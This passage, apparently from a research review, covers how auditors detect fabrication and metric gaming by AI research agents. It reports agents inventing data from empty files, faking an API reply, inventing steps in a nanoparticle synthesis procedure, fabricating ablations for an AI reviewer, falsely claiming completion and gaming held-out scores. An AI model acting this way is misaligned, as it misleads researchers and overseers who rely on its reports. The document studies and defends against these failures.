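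Text classifiers can detect patterns less obvious than odd phrases. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and as many presumed genuine ones. On test papers excluded from training, it caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It then flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers.

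Many of those flags may be false, depending on how common mill papers are. If 100 of every 1,000 papers come from mills, the classifier will catch 87 of them and wrongly flag 36 of the other 900, so about 30% of its flags will be false. If only 24 in 1,000 come from mills, it will catch 21 and wrongly flag 39, so most of its flags will be false. It may also wrongly flag more than 4% of ordinary papers, because the presumed genuine papers behind that error rate came mainly from top journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research. The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from China, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to mills and how much to shared writing habits. Scancar and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for a person to look further, not as proof of fraud.

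### Testing agents and their reviewers

An auditor can use the editor test on AI agents with few changes. The auditor could compare units such as agent configurations (a particular model with its tools and settings), prompts, or the reviewers who approve the write-ups, who may be people or LLM judges (language models that grade another system's output). The auditor checks a set of outputs from each unit for faults and tests whether any unit has more faults than chance would explain.

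Suppose a reviewer approved 200 outputs, and 2.4% of approved outputs are faulty overall, a rate that comes from experiments on metric gaming by alignment agents. The expected number of faults is 200 × 0.024 = 4.8. If the auditor finds 14, the probability of a result at least that bad is:

P(X ≥ 14) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.024ᵏ × 0.976²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004

The sum runs from k = 0 to 13, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 200. A reviewer with an average fault rate would get a result this bad about 4 times in 10,000.

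If the project has 40 reviewers, the auditor should also correct for the number of tests. In this example, each of the 40 approved 200 outputs, and three of them have ten or more faults:

| Faults among 200 outputs | Chance of at least that many | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.00375 | No |
| 9 or fewer (37 reviewers) | 0.054 or more | 0.05 at most | No |

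The reviewer with ten faults would look suspicious if considered alone, but the procedure doesn't flag them because about one in 40 average reviewers should have ten or more by chance.

The test is much weaker for small samples. A reviewer with three faults in 20 outputs has a fault rate of 15%, more than twice that of the reviewer with 14 in 200. But three or more faults would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time, which isn't rare enough to be significant after correcting for 40 tests. An auditor who splits the outputs by every combination of model, prompt and reviewer will soon have groups too small to test.

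The expected number of faults also depends on how difficult the tasks are. Suppose that half of the 200 outputs came from easy tasks with a 1% fault rate and half from hard tasks with an 8% rate. The expected number of faults is then nine, and 14 or more would occur about 7% of the time. An auditor who knows the usual fault rate for each kind of task can allow for this with the Poisson binomial test.

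The auditor can also adapt the image network by linking write-ups that share something separate runs should not have in common, such as the same long stretch of training log. This can reveal a problem before anyone checks each reported number against its own run.

A flag should lead to more checking, not an automatic penalty. The screening method in *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) ranks unusual groups of authors, papers and journals, and leaves the decision to a person. In the example, the auditor found no fault in 186 of the reviewer's 200 approved outputs, so discarding all 200 would be wrong.

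### Where the comparison fails

A paper mill has customers and a reason to hide. Nobody is selling the agents' papers, and a reviewer with a high fault rate may just have a poor prompt or the same blind spots as the agents. The operator can often fix this by changing the prompt or the reviewer model. Agents could still do something like journal hopping if they are rewarded for approval and can choose their reviewers, because they may learn to prefer lenient ones. The operator can prevent this by assigning reviewers at random.

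Similarity between papers is also weaker evidence of misconduct when agents wrote them. If two unconnected human teams publish the same unusual sentence, one probably copied it or both used the same source. Two copies of one model may write the same sentence, organise their code the same way and choose the same method without either having seen the other's work. Nearly all of Chen and colleagues' methods for reducing sycophancy shared one technique, without any dishonesty. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) acknowledges that even among people, researchers can't tell for certain whether a group that cites itself heavily is a cartel or just very specialised. Porter and McIntosh's alternative, studying who works with whom, won't help much either, because copies of a model have no careers or history of collaboration.

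The auditor therefore needs to know how similar honest outputs are. The auditor can run the same model on the same task several times, confirm that the work is sound, and measure how much the write-ups have in common. Only similarity well beyond that level is suspicious. Some matches need an explanation even between copies of the same model. For example, two training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of a run) should rarely produce scores that agree to six decimal places.

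Shared weights also affect the fault test, which assumes that each output fails independently. Suppose the 200 outputs came in 20 groups of ten, and the outputs in each group shared evaluation code, so that either all ten were faulty or none were. If each group had a 2.4% chance of being faulty, the expected number of faulty outputs would still be 4.8. But the chance of 14 or more would rise from 0.04% to about 8%, because two faulty groups would be enough. When several faults have the same cause, the auditor should count them as one and test the groups instead of the individual outputs.

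## When research agents report work they did not do

Patterns across many outputs can help an auditor decide where to look, but checking whether an agent did the work described in a particular paper requires comparing the paper with the agent's code, logs and result files. An early test of this kind, *MLR-Bench* (2025), reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Later papers often quote this figure, but according to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), it comes from only one agent, Claude Code, which based its results on unverified synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. Newer tests cover more agents and give more detail about what goes wrong.

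### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nobody had published answers against which to grade the agents' work, so each scientist helped write a list of conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet.

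Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, and conditions covering integrity, completeness and the scientist's standard for a successful result. It had to hand in a new paper, the code and the logs. The agents knew the integrity rules in advance, including one that numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry. They had internet access and no time limit, and the team restarted each agent up to five times, stopping early if the agent judged its own submission complete. Hidden rules and lack of time therefore can't explain the failures.

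Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Average share of integrity criteria met | Papers that met all of them | Papers that met at least 90% | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 2 |
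| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The pass rule was demanding because a paper had to meet every integrity criterion, and there were about 18 per paper. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time and its failures are independent, only 40% of its papers would pass (0.95¹⁸). If papers had to meet only 90% of the criteria, they could miss one and still pass, and the agent's pass rate would rise to 77%. An agent that meets each criterion 65% of the time would have a pass rate below 1% under either rule.

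The actual results were similar. The 90% rule raised the number of passes from 21 to 31, but all ten new passes came from the three agents that already had some. The strict rule therefore makes the best agents look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain why the other six failed every time. Versions of the same model also differed widely, with Claude Opus 5 meeting 60% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 meeting 90%.

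The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, in 90 submissions. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed to have completed work that the agent never did. Blatant cheating was rarer. Only two submissions had results typed directly into the code and presented as computed, though 23 used held-out data during development. (A submission could have several faults.)

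These counts come from an AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, which also graded its own papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that a second judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. The paper also found that most of the unsupported numbers it checked were real results attached to the wrong experiment, so a failed integrity check usually doesn't mean that the agent invented its data.

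### When the data are missing

In the open problems, an agent could in principle do all the work honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests what happens when it can't. Each of its 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, contains an obstacle, such as an empty data file or an instruction to use a tool the agent couldn't access. The right response was to admit the problem.

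The team gave seven models the same simple set of tools and ran each model once on every scenario, for 231 runs. People then graded the reports and logs against a checklist written beforehand. They failed a run for clear misconduct and marked it as flawed if the work was unsound but not dishonest. They failed 36 runs, or 15.6%. Failed and flawed runs together made up 34.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one of its 33 runs, GPT-5.2 two, DeepSeek V3.2 three, Gemini 3.1 Pro five, Qwen 3.5 six, GLM 5 Pro seven and Kimi 2.5 Pro twelve.

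In one scenario, Claude was asked to analyse vibration and temperature readings from industrial machines, but the file contained nine column headings and no readings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named machines that weren't in the file, and recommended a maintenance schedule. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

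Agents behaved similarly when they lacked tools or information. One task required the agent to analyse interviews by calling a particular Claude model over the internet, but the agent had no access key. Qwen wrote a fake reply from the model, including a message number and usage statistics, and reported its findings as if the call had worked. In another task, Kimi had to turn incomplete laboratory notes into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles, where a wrong detail could injure someone. Some steps in the notes were marked "not fully written here", and Kimi filled them in with details such as a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, which it attributed to the literature.

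The agents did much better at following rules that are familiar in data science. Nobody found any cases of tuning on the test set or reporting only the favourable metrics. Yang and colleagues think the models have learned these rules well but have not learned to stop when evidence is missing. They may be overestimating how well the models have learned the rules, given that 23 submissions in Lee and colleagues' study used held-out data during development. Those projects ran for hours and gave the agents many more chances to break the rule.

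The study is small, with three scenarios per kind of misconduct. The authors graded the runs themselves and did not measure how often two graders agreed. The failure rate is also a poor guide to ordinary research, where most data files are not empty.

### Experiments invented for a reviewer

*SciIntegrity-Bench* used simple agents that worked alone. Many research systems also have an AI reviewer that reads a draft and suggests improvements. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built such a system and described how the reviewer made fabrication worse.

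The system starts from a published paper and its code. It proposes an improvement, runs experiments until the new method beats the old one, and then runs ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see how much that part matters. A writing agent turns the results into a paper and revises it in response to an AI reviewer's comments. When the reviewer called the ablations insufficient, the writing agent often fabricated new ones. The review score then went up, because the reviewer saw only the paper and could not tell that the new experiments had never been run.

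Miyai and colleagues told the writing agent "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" if a reviewer asked for something it could not provide. The agent still tended to invent results unless it also had enough information about the real ones. A structured summary of each experiment, with its settings and outcome, helped more. This makes sense because the experiments are over by the time the writing begins, so the writing agent can't run an ablation that the reviewer wants. The ban gives it nothing to write instead, and it may not even know which ablations exist. With a full list of real results, it can answer the reviewer with those.

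Even with both measures, the finished papers described some side experiments that nobody had run. These were in the ablations and analysis, not the main results, so a reader could easily miss them. For one of the three starting papers, the drafts with the highest review scores contained more false numbers and claims than the draft the team selected. The report doesn't include how often the agent invented results with and without each measure, so readers can't tell how much the measures helped.

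### Why agents do this

One cause is pressure to finish. Yang and colleagues tested this on the three scenarios with missing data. Their standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask questions or give up because of missing data. They ran each model three times with these instructions and three times without them, for 63 runs in each condition. The instructions mostly affected whether agents disclosed that they had made up data. Without them, the share of runs in which an agent made up data and didn't disclose it fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the share in which it made up data at all hardly changed, from 57.1% to 55.6%.

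The paper's abstract says that all seven models generated data in these scenarios, but GPT-5.2 did not do so in any of its 18 repeated runs. The behaviour is therefore common but avoidable. Yang and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards models for continuing and treats stopping as failure. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Some pressure may also have remained in the second condition, because the program's tool instructions described quitting as "project failure" and the program did not let an agent declare a task done without a written report.

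Agents also claim success when they have failed. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models running in Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

Poor records are another cause. In Lee and colleagues' study, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments or a log for each training run. An agent that writes its paper thousands of steps after an experiment may have few records to check its account against. At step 1,922 of one run, Claude Opus 4.8 declared a table of a model's input features complete. More than 500 steps later, it noticed and fixed a mismatch between the table, which listed 17 features, and the paper, which claimed 27. It had added ten features without updating the table.

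There is only weak evidence that longer runs produce less reliable papers. The slowest agents tended to do worse, but they were also among the weakest models. When Lee and colleagues compared different runs by the same agent, the longer ones met about as many integrity criteria as the shorter ones. Keeping good records is probably more important than limiting the length of runs.

Agents also check their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues examined the full logs of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. The other six all came from GPT-5.6-Sol. In one of the 58, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch program instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 out of 41 complete,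 and the agent kept trusting it while four planned experiments were missing. None of the 64 submissions came from GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents may check themselves more strictly.

Separate checks can greatly reduce false reporting. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only once the system itself enforced the checks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a lead agent instructed to double-check its helpers caught five false or misleading reports from them, and the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. That study covered only two projects, but it shows that false reporting can be avoided.

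Finally, reviewers often reward a paper for looking complete. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above its average for human submissions to a leading conference. The team then checked the papers against the agents' files and found results that didn't match in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 77% of Kimi Code's and 5% of Codex's. If developers select or train agents on scores from a reviewer who can't see the files, they will favour papers that look thorough, whether or not the work was done.

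### Whether "fabrication" is the right word

Lee and colleagues call the 114 failed submissions "not honest", and Yang and colleagues describe some agents as building a false trail of evidence. Both descriptions suggest that the agents meant to mislead, which is rarely clear from the logs. In the case of the empty data file, the agent invented its readings with a script that looked like an ordinary data-cleaning program. It may have been hiding the invention, or it may have copied the usual form of research code from its training data.

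The definition of fabrication for agents doesn't depend on intent, so the invented machine readings and ablations count as fabrication. If a number has no source in the files, an auditor should call it unverified rather than fabricated, because the agent may have run a calculation without saving it, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out. An agent that does less than the task requires and says so hasn't fabricated anything either. In one experiment that called for 40 training images, for example, Claude Opus 5 used four and stated this among the paper's limitations. But the paper's conclusions also have to take the disclosed problem into account. Yang and colleagues found agents that admitted a problem in one section and left their main findings and recommendations unchanged.

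An auditor can decide what to fix by looking at what the agent had seen before it made a false claim. If the log shows that an experiment failed and the agent then reported a result for it, the agent had the correct information and didn't use it, so the operator should look at the prompt, the reward and the model. If the agent relied on a faulty checker, as Claude Fable 5 did, the better fix is to build the checker from the original plan. The auditor needs the log to tell these two cases apart because both could put the same false sentence in a paper.

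### What this means for alignment research

These studies cover the natural sciences, machine learning and computer science more broadly, and none set out to test alignment research. The closest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which was one of 13 subjects Zhang and colleagues covered. Some of the tasks were also unusually hard, and Yang and colleagues made theirs impossible to complete honestly. The failure rates therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for alignment work.

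The same causes are likely to affect alignment research, because its agents use the same kinds of models and also run experiments, keep logs and write reports. These agents also have many chances to substitute invented data for real data. Suppose an agent has to measure sycophancy in another model over the internet, and the connection fails. The agent could write the model's replies itself, as Qwen did, and score those, but the result would then describe the agent's idea of how the other model behaves.

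In set-ups like Chen and colleagues', a separate program scores each trained model, so the agent can't simply make up the main result, but nothing similar protects the rest of the write-up. An agent could truthfully report that its method closed half the gap on a sycophancy test, then describe an ablation it never ran to explain why. People who want to use the method on a more powerful model would rely on that explanation, since they need to know which part of the method produced the improvement. An auditor who checks only the leaderboard score would miss the invented ablation.

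## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

The most direct way to catch an invented ablation is to trace each reported number through the records to the run that produced it, a path called the number's provenance. This requires the agent's files. An auditor who has only the paper can use simpler checks, which sometimes reveal errors but never confirm that a number is right.

### Checks that need only the paper

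Some numbers in a paper can be calculated from others. Many statistical tests produce a test statistic and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. A reader can calculate the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the amount of data. If a paper reports F(1, 23) = 4.5 and p = .23, at least one of those numbers is wrong, because that test statistic and those degrees of freedom give a p-value of about .045.

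A program called statcheck automatically checks whether reported p-values match their test statistics. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the papers with such tests had at least one mismatch, and one in eight had a mismatch that could have changed the conclusion. But statcheck reads only results in one standard format and misses most tables. In a comparison with a manual check, it read 67.5% of the results. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gave it 52 made-up results, each labelled with a different letter, and it misclassified 43 of them as chi-square tests. It would find little to check in alignment write-ups, which mostly report benchmark scores.

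The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) suits benchmark scores better. It relies on the fact that whole numbers add up to a whole number. In an example from *Tools of the data detective*, 25 people rate their mood from 1 to 7, and a researcher reports an average of 6.98. For the average to round to 6.98, the total would have to lie between 25 × 6.975 = 174.375 and 25 × 6.985 = 174.625. No whole number lies in that range, so the average is impossible. Such errors usually result from carelessness rather than dishonesty.

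Accuracy on a benchmark is also an average of whole numbers, since each answer counts as 0 or 1. On a test with 500 questions, an accuracy of 63.5% would need between 317.25 and 317.75 correct answers, which is impossible. But if the agent averaged three runs on the same questions, there were 1,500 answers, and 952 correct ones would give 63.5%, so the auditor needs to know how the agent calculated the score. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which a critic called several averages impossible after treating each score as a single rating. Each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. The test also catches fewer errors as samples grow, and with 1,000 or more answers, nearly any accuracy with one decimal place is possible.

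Machine learning papers often report several scores from one test, and each score restricts the values the others can take. *mlscorecheck* (2023) uses an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. If a classifier gets 81 of the positive items and 850 of the negative ones right, its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positive items it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, is 0.4894. Suppose an agent reports the same sensitivity and F1 score but an accuracy of 0.8473. With a sensitivity of 0.81, that accuracy requires 851 correct negative items, which would make the F1 score 0.4909, so at least one of the three reported numbers must be wrong.

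*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes how to automate this check. A program looks for whole-number counts that would produce all the reported scores. If none exist, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

None of these checks can detect invented numbers that are consistent with each other. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, tried to recognise invented tables by their style. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers with made-up results and compared them with 1,012 papers by people. The made-up tables had convincing headings and row labels, but their numbers were often too tidy, with more repeated values and smoother trends. The team's main measure uses another language model to compare the numbers in a table with its text:

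mismatch = slog(PPL(numbers) − PPL(text))

Perplexity (PPL) is higher for sequences the model predicts less well. The function slog(z) = sign(z) × log(1 + |z|) reduces the influence of extreme values. A high mismatch means a table has ordinary headings but unusual numbers.

This measure, combined with other features of the tables, caught 93% of the fabricated papers at a setting that wrongly flagged about 5% of the human-written ones. At the same setting, it caught only 22% of papers fabricated by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers to review by hand.

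It may be even less suitable for alignment research. People wrote all the genuine papers in the test, so the method may partly detect AI authorship instead of fabrication. The team did not test it on AI-written papers about real experiments, and an auditor of research agents would need that test. The method is also unlikely to catch misattribution, where an agent reports a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run, because the number was actually measured and may look natural.

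### Matching numbers to result files

Lee and colleagues released the agents' working files along with the 135 papers from their test on open scientific problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used these files to build a checker that searches for the source of each reported number. It uses no language model, so it always produces the same result for the same files.

The checker first extracts claims from the paper. A claim is any number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. The checker also stores the surrounding 160 characters as context or, for a claim in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

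It then indexes the result files, such as logs and data tables, and stores each value with context such as its field and file names. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own writing isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

Next, it looks for matching values. A claim v with d decimal places matches a value u in the files if they agree after rounding:

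|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, it also tries 100 × u, so that 8.04% can match 0.0804. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw numbers, because a paper's results rarely come from there.

A match shows only that the number exists somewhere. To find out whether it is the right number, the checker compares the words around the claim with the words attached to the value:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

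C is the set of meaningful words in the claim's context, and E is the same set for the value in the files. Suppose C has eight words, E has five, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √8), or 0.34. If they shared only one word, the score would be 0.10. When a claim has several matches, the checker uses the highest score, S.

A high score can still be a coincidence, especially if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. They differ from the claim by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. The checker then calculates:

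p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11

The checker certifies a claim if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. The claim has to score higher than all ten decoys, because p is 0.09 if none of them reach its score and 0.18 if one does. A claim with no match outside the bulk data is untraced. Every other claim is unattributed, meaning the value exists but the checker couldn't identify its source.

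In one paper, an agent reported that the half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. This matched two values in the files. The better match, 0.87487 in a field named "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. None of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the checker certified the claim.

Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a part of a model that turns data into a more useful form. This value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting. Its match score of 0.11 was just below the threshold, so the claim remained unattributed. A human annotator also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

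### Most unsupported numbers were real

To test the checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, without seeing the checker's verdicts. They classed 211 as results and the rest as settings or extraction errors. The annotators could trace 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six had no source in the files. After the team corrected for having sampled extra certified claims, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

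Some of the mistakes were subtle. One agent reported a standard deviation, which measures spread, as an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as the score of its new method. Other mistakes made little sense. One agent reported a quantum circuit's overhead as a factor of 1.57, but 1.57 appeared in the files only as a time in seconds.

Checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files therefore catches few of these errors. In the team's samples, this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The full checker did much better, and 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%) were traceable.

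Most of this improvement came from comparing contexts. The decoy test didn't make the checker more accurate on the labelled claims, but it reduced the share of deliberately false values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The checker also skips whole numbers, so it would miss two errors that the benchmark's LLM judge found. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. An auditor should compare such counts with the logs separately, since they are common in alignment write-ups and affect how much a reader trusts the result.

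### Why "not verified" doesn't mean "false"

The checker certified only 23% of the claims in the papers the team set aside for the final test. An estimated 57% of the claims it didn't certify were traceable. In the sample the team used during development, the figure was 72%.

Suppose a paper contains 100 numerical results. At the rates in the final test, the checker would certify about 23. Of the other 77, about 44 would be traceable and 33 would not. An auditor who rejected every number the checker didn't certify would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

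Good numbers often fail the check for ordinary reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words are irrelevant to any given one, which lowers the score. In a large grid of similar results, the decoys may match real values with nearly the same labels. Sometimes the checker finds the right value but selects a vaguely labelled log line. A person should therefore review any uncertified claim.

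The share of certified claims can still help compare agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions, and on average it certified 76% of the claims by GPT-6-Astra, 63% of those by GPT-5.6-Sol and between 8% and 17% of those by each of the other seven agents. The figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from only four papers. The checker seemed to recognise traceable claims from GPT-5.6-Sol and from the other agents about equally well, so differences in file format probably don't explain the gap.

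The checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims, even though the LLM judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. One possible reason is that the judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it mostly checked the main results. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported those correctly and been less careful with the rest. The team didn't label enough of this agent's claims to test that hypothesis.

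### Using a language model to verify claims

A language model can recognise that two descriptions mean the same thing even if they share few words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide, context and three best matches that the human annotators saw, and asked it to label each claim. They compared the methods on 129 claims that they hadn't used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable.

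| Method | Claims accepted | Wrongly accepted | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 33 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 6 | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 11 | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 1 | 54% |

The language model accepted far more of the supported claims than the checker did, and about the same share of the claims it accepted were unsupported. But it was worse at rejecting unsupported claims, accepting 19 of the 53 across all 211 labelled results, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were misattributed numbers, the most common kind of error in these papers.

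The two methods work well together. If both accept a claim, an auditor can be fairly confident that it is traceable. Claims that only the language model accepted were traceable 80% of the time in this test, so such claims could go into a lower-priority queue for human review. Reviewers should start with the claims that neither method accepts.

### How far to trust an LLM judge of integrity

GPT-6-Astra, the judge in Lee and colleagues' study, was also the agent with the best results. A model may favour work that resembles its own, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria.

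The new judge passed 12 of the 30, while the original, GPT-6-Astra, passed six. The new judge passed seven that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed one that it had passed. Both judges still ranked the groups of agents in the same order. OpenAI's agents failed the smallest share of integrity criteria (3.5% according to GPT-6-Astra and 1.3% according to Claude Opus 5.5), followed by Anthropic's (16.7% and 8.1%) and the open-weight models (27.6% and 23.9%).

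This makes it less likely that GPT-6-Astra's good result came only from judging itself. The checker, which has no stake in any developer, also certified the largest share of GPT-6-Astra's claims. But neither result rules out favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra towards every group, and most of all towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference between groups could be due to chance. The two judges also ran in different software, which could explain some of their disagreement. Nobody checked which judge was right when they disagreed, so the true pass rate is unknown.

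A judge can also reach different verdicts on the same submission. Lee and colleagues had both models judge the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra reached the same verdict on integrity all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria, but under the strict pass rule, a single changed answer could reverse the verdict. The official results use a majority of four runs, which reduces this problem but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

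Lee and colleagues also compared their judge with human scientists, and the two agreed completely on whether papers had met the project's goal. This agreement only weakly supports the integrity verdicts, because the scientists answered questions about the goal, weaknesses and quality of the papers, not about whether the numbers matched the logs. The 256 hand-labelled numbers are better evidence, though they cover only one part of integrity.

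Auditors of alignment research should avoid using the same model as both agent and judge, and should name the judge whenever they report a pass rate. If one set of papers has a 40% pass rate from one judge and another set has a 20% pass rate from a different judge, that doesn't show that the first set is better.

### What a laboratory needs to record

The common errors suggest which records an auditor needs.

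| What to record | Example of an error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A run number and random seed for every result | One run's score reported as the average of several |
| The full configuration, including the model and method | The baseline's score reported for the new method |
| The exact metric, statistic and unit | A standard deviation reported as an average |
| The version of the code and test data | Two methods compared on different versions of a test |
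| Complete logs | 320 passes through the data reported as 400 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | The best three of ten runs reported as the only three |

For example, the record for a sycophancy result might show that run 147 used seed 3, a particular version of the code and the second version of the test, and that the model stayed truthful in 140 of 200 cases. An auditor who sees 70% in the paper can then look up the run directly. If the agent reports an average of several runs, the record should list all of them and include the program that calculated the average. An auditor can't trace numbers that the agent works out while writing and never saves.

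Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert numbers into their papers from the result files instead of retyping them. An agent could still choose the wrong field, but the mistake would be much easier to find because each number would be linked to its source.

The software that runs the experiments should create these records automatically. Lee and colleagues' agents had instructions to keep plans and logs, but nearly all the submissions still had gaps. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the records, because the checker treats any result file as evidence. If an agent invented a number and saved it in a well-labelled file, the checker could certify it.

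### Traceable results from bad experiments

Even a perfect record of where a number came from doesn't show that the underlying data is real. If Claude had saved the average of its invented machine readings under a clear name, that number would have been easy to trace, even though no machine had produced the data. To catch this, an auditor needs a record that goes back past the result file to the original data. In an alignment experiment that tests another model over the internet, for instance, the auditor could compare the replies with that model's request log.

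An experiment can also be unsound even when its data are genuine. An agent might accidentally train a model on the questions from a sycophancy test and then report the model's score on the same test. The score could be traced correctly from the paper to the run's logs, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves on questions it hasn't seen.

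## Metric gaming in automated alignment experiments

An agent can get a good score from a bad experiment without making up data. For example, it can train on the test questions, and agents have also found methods that their operators did not expect. The best evidence comes from experiments in which agents spend days trying to improve one score while software logs what they do. Anthropic ran two large experiments of this kind in 2026. These experiments also show that luck can inflate a score even when every agent follows the rules.

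### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model labels training data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than they are. A good method gets the strong model to outperform the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

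The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

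The agents worked about seven times as many hours as the researchers, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. The researchers' 0.23 is therefore a reasonable starting point for the task, but it doesn't measure the best that people could do.

A more serious problem is that the agents could submit as often as they liked and see their score on the test data each time. Wen and colleagues call this data held-out because the agents never saw the correct answers. But the agents still optimised against it, and the team accepts that it was a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 could therefore be too high, and better evidence has to come from data that was not used in the search.

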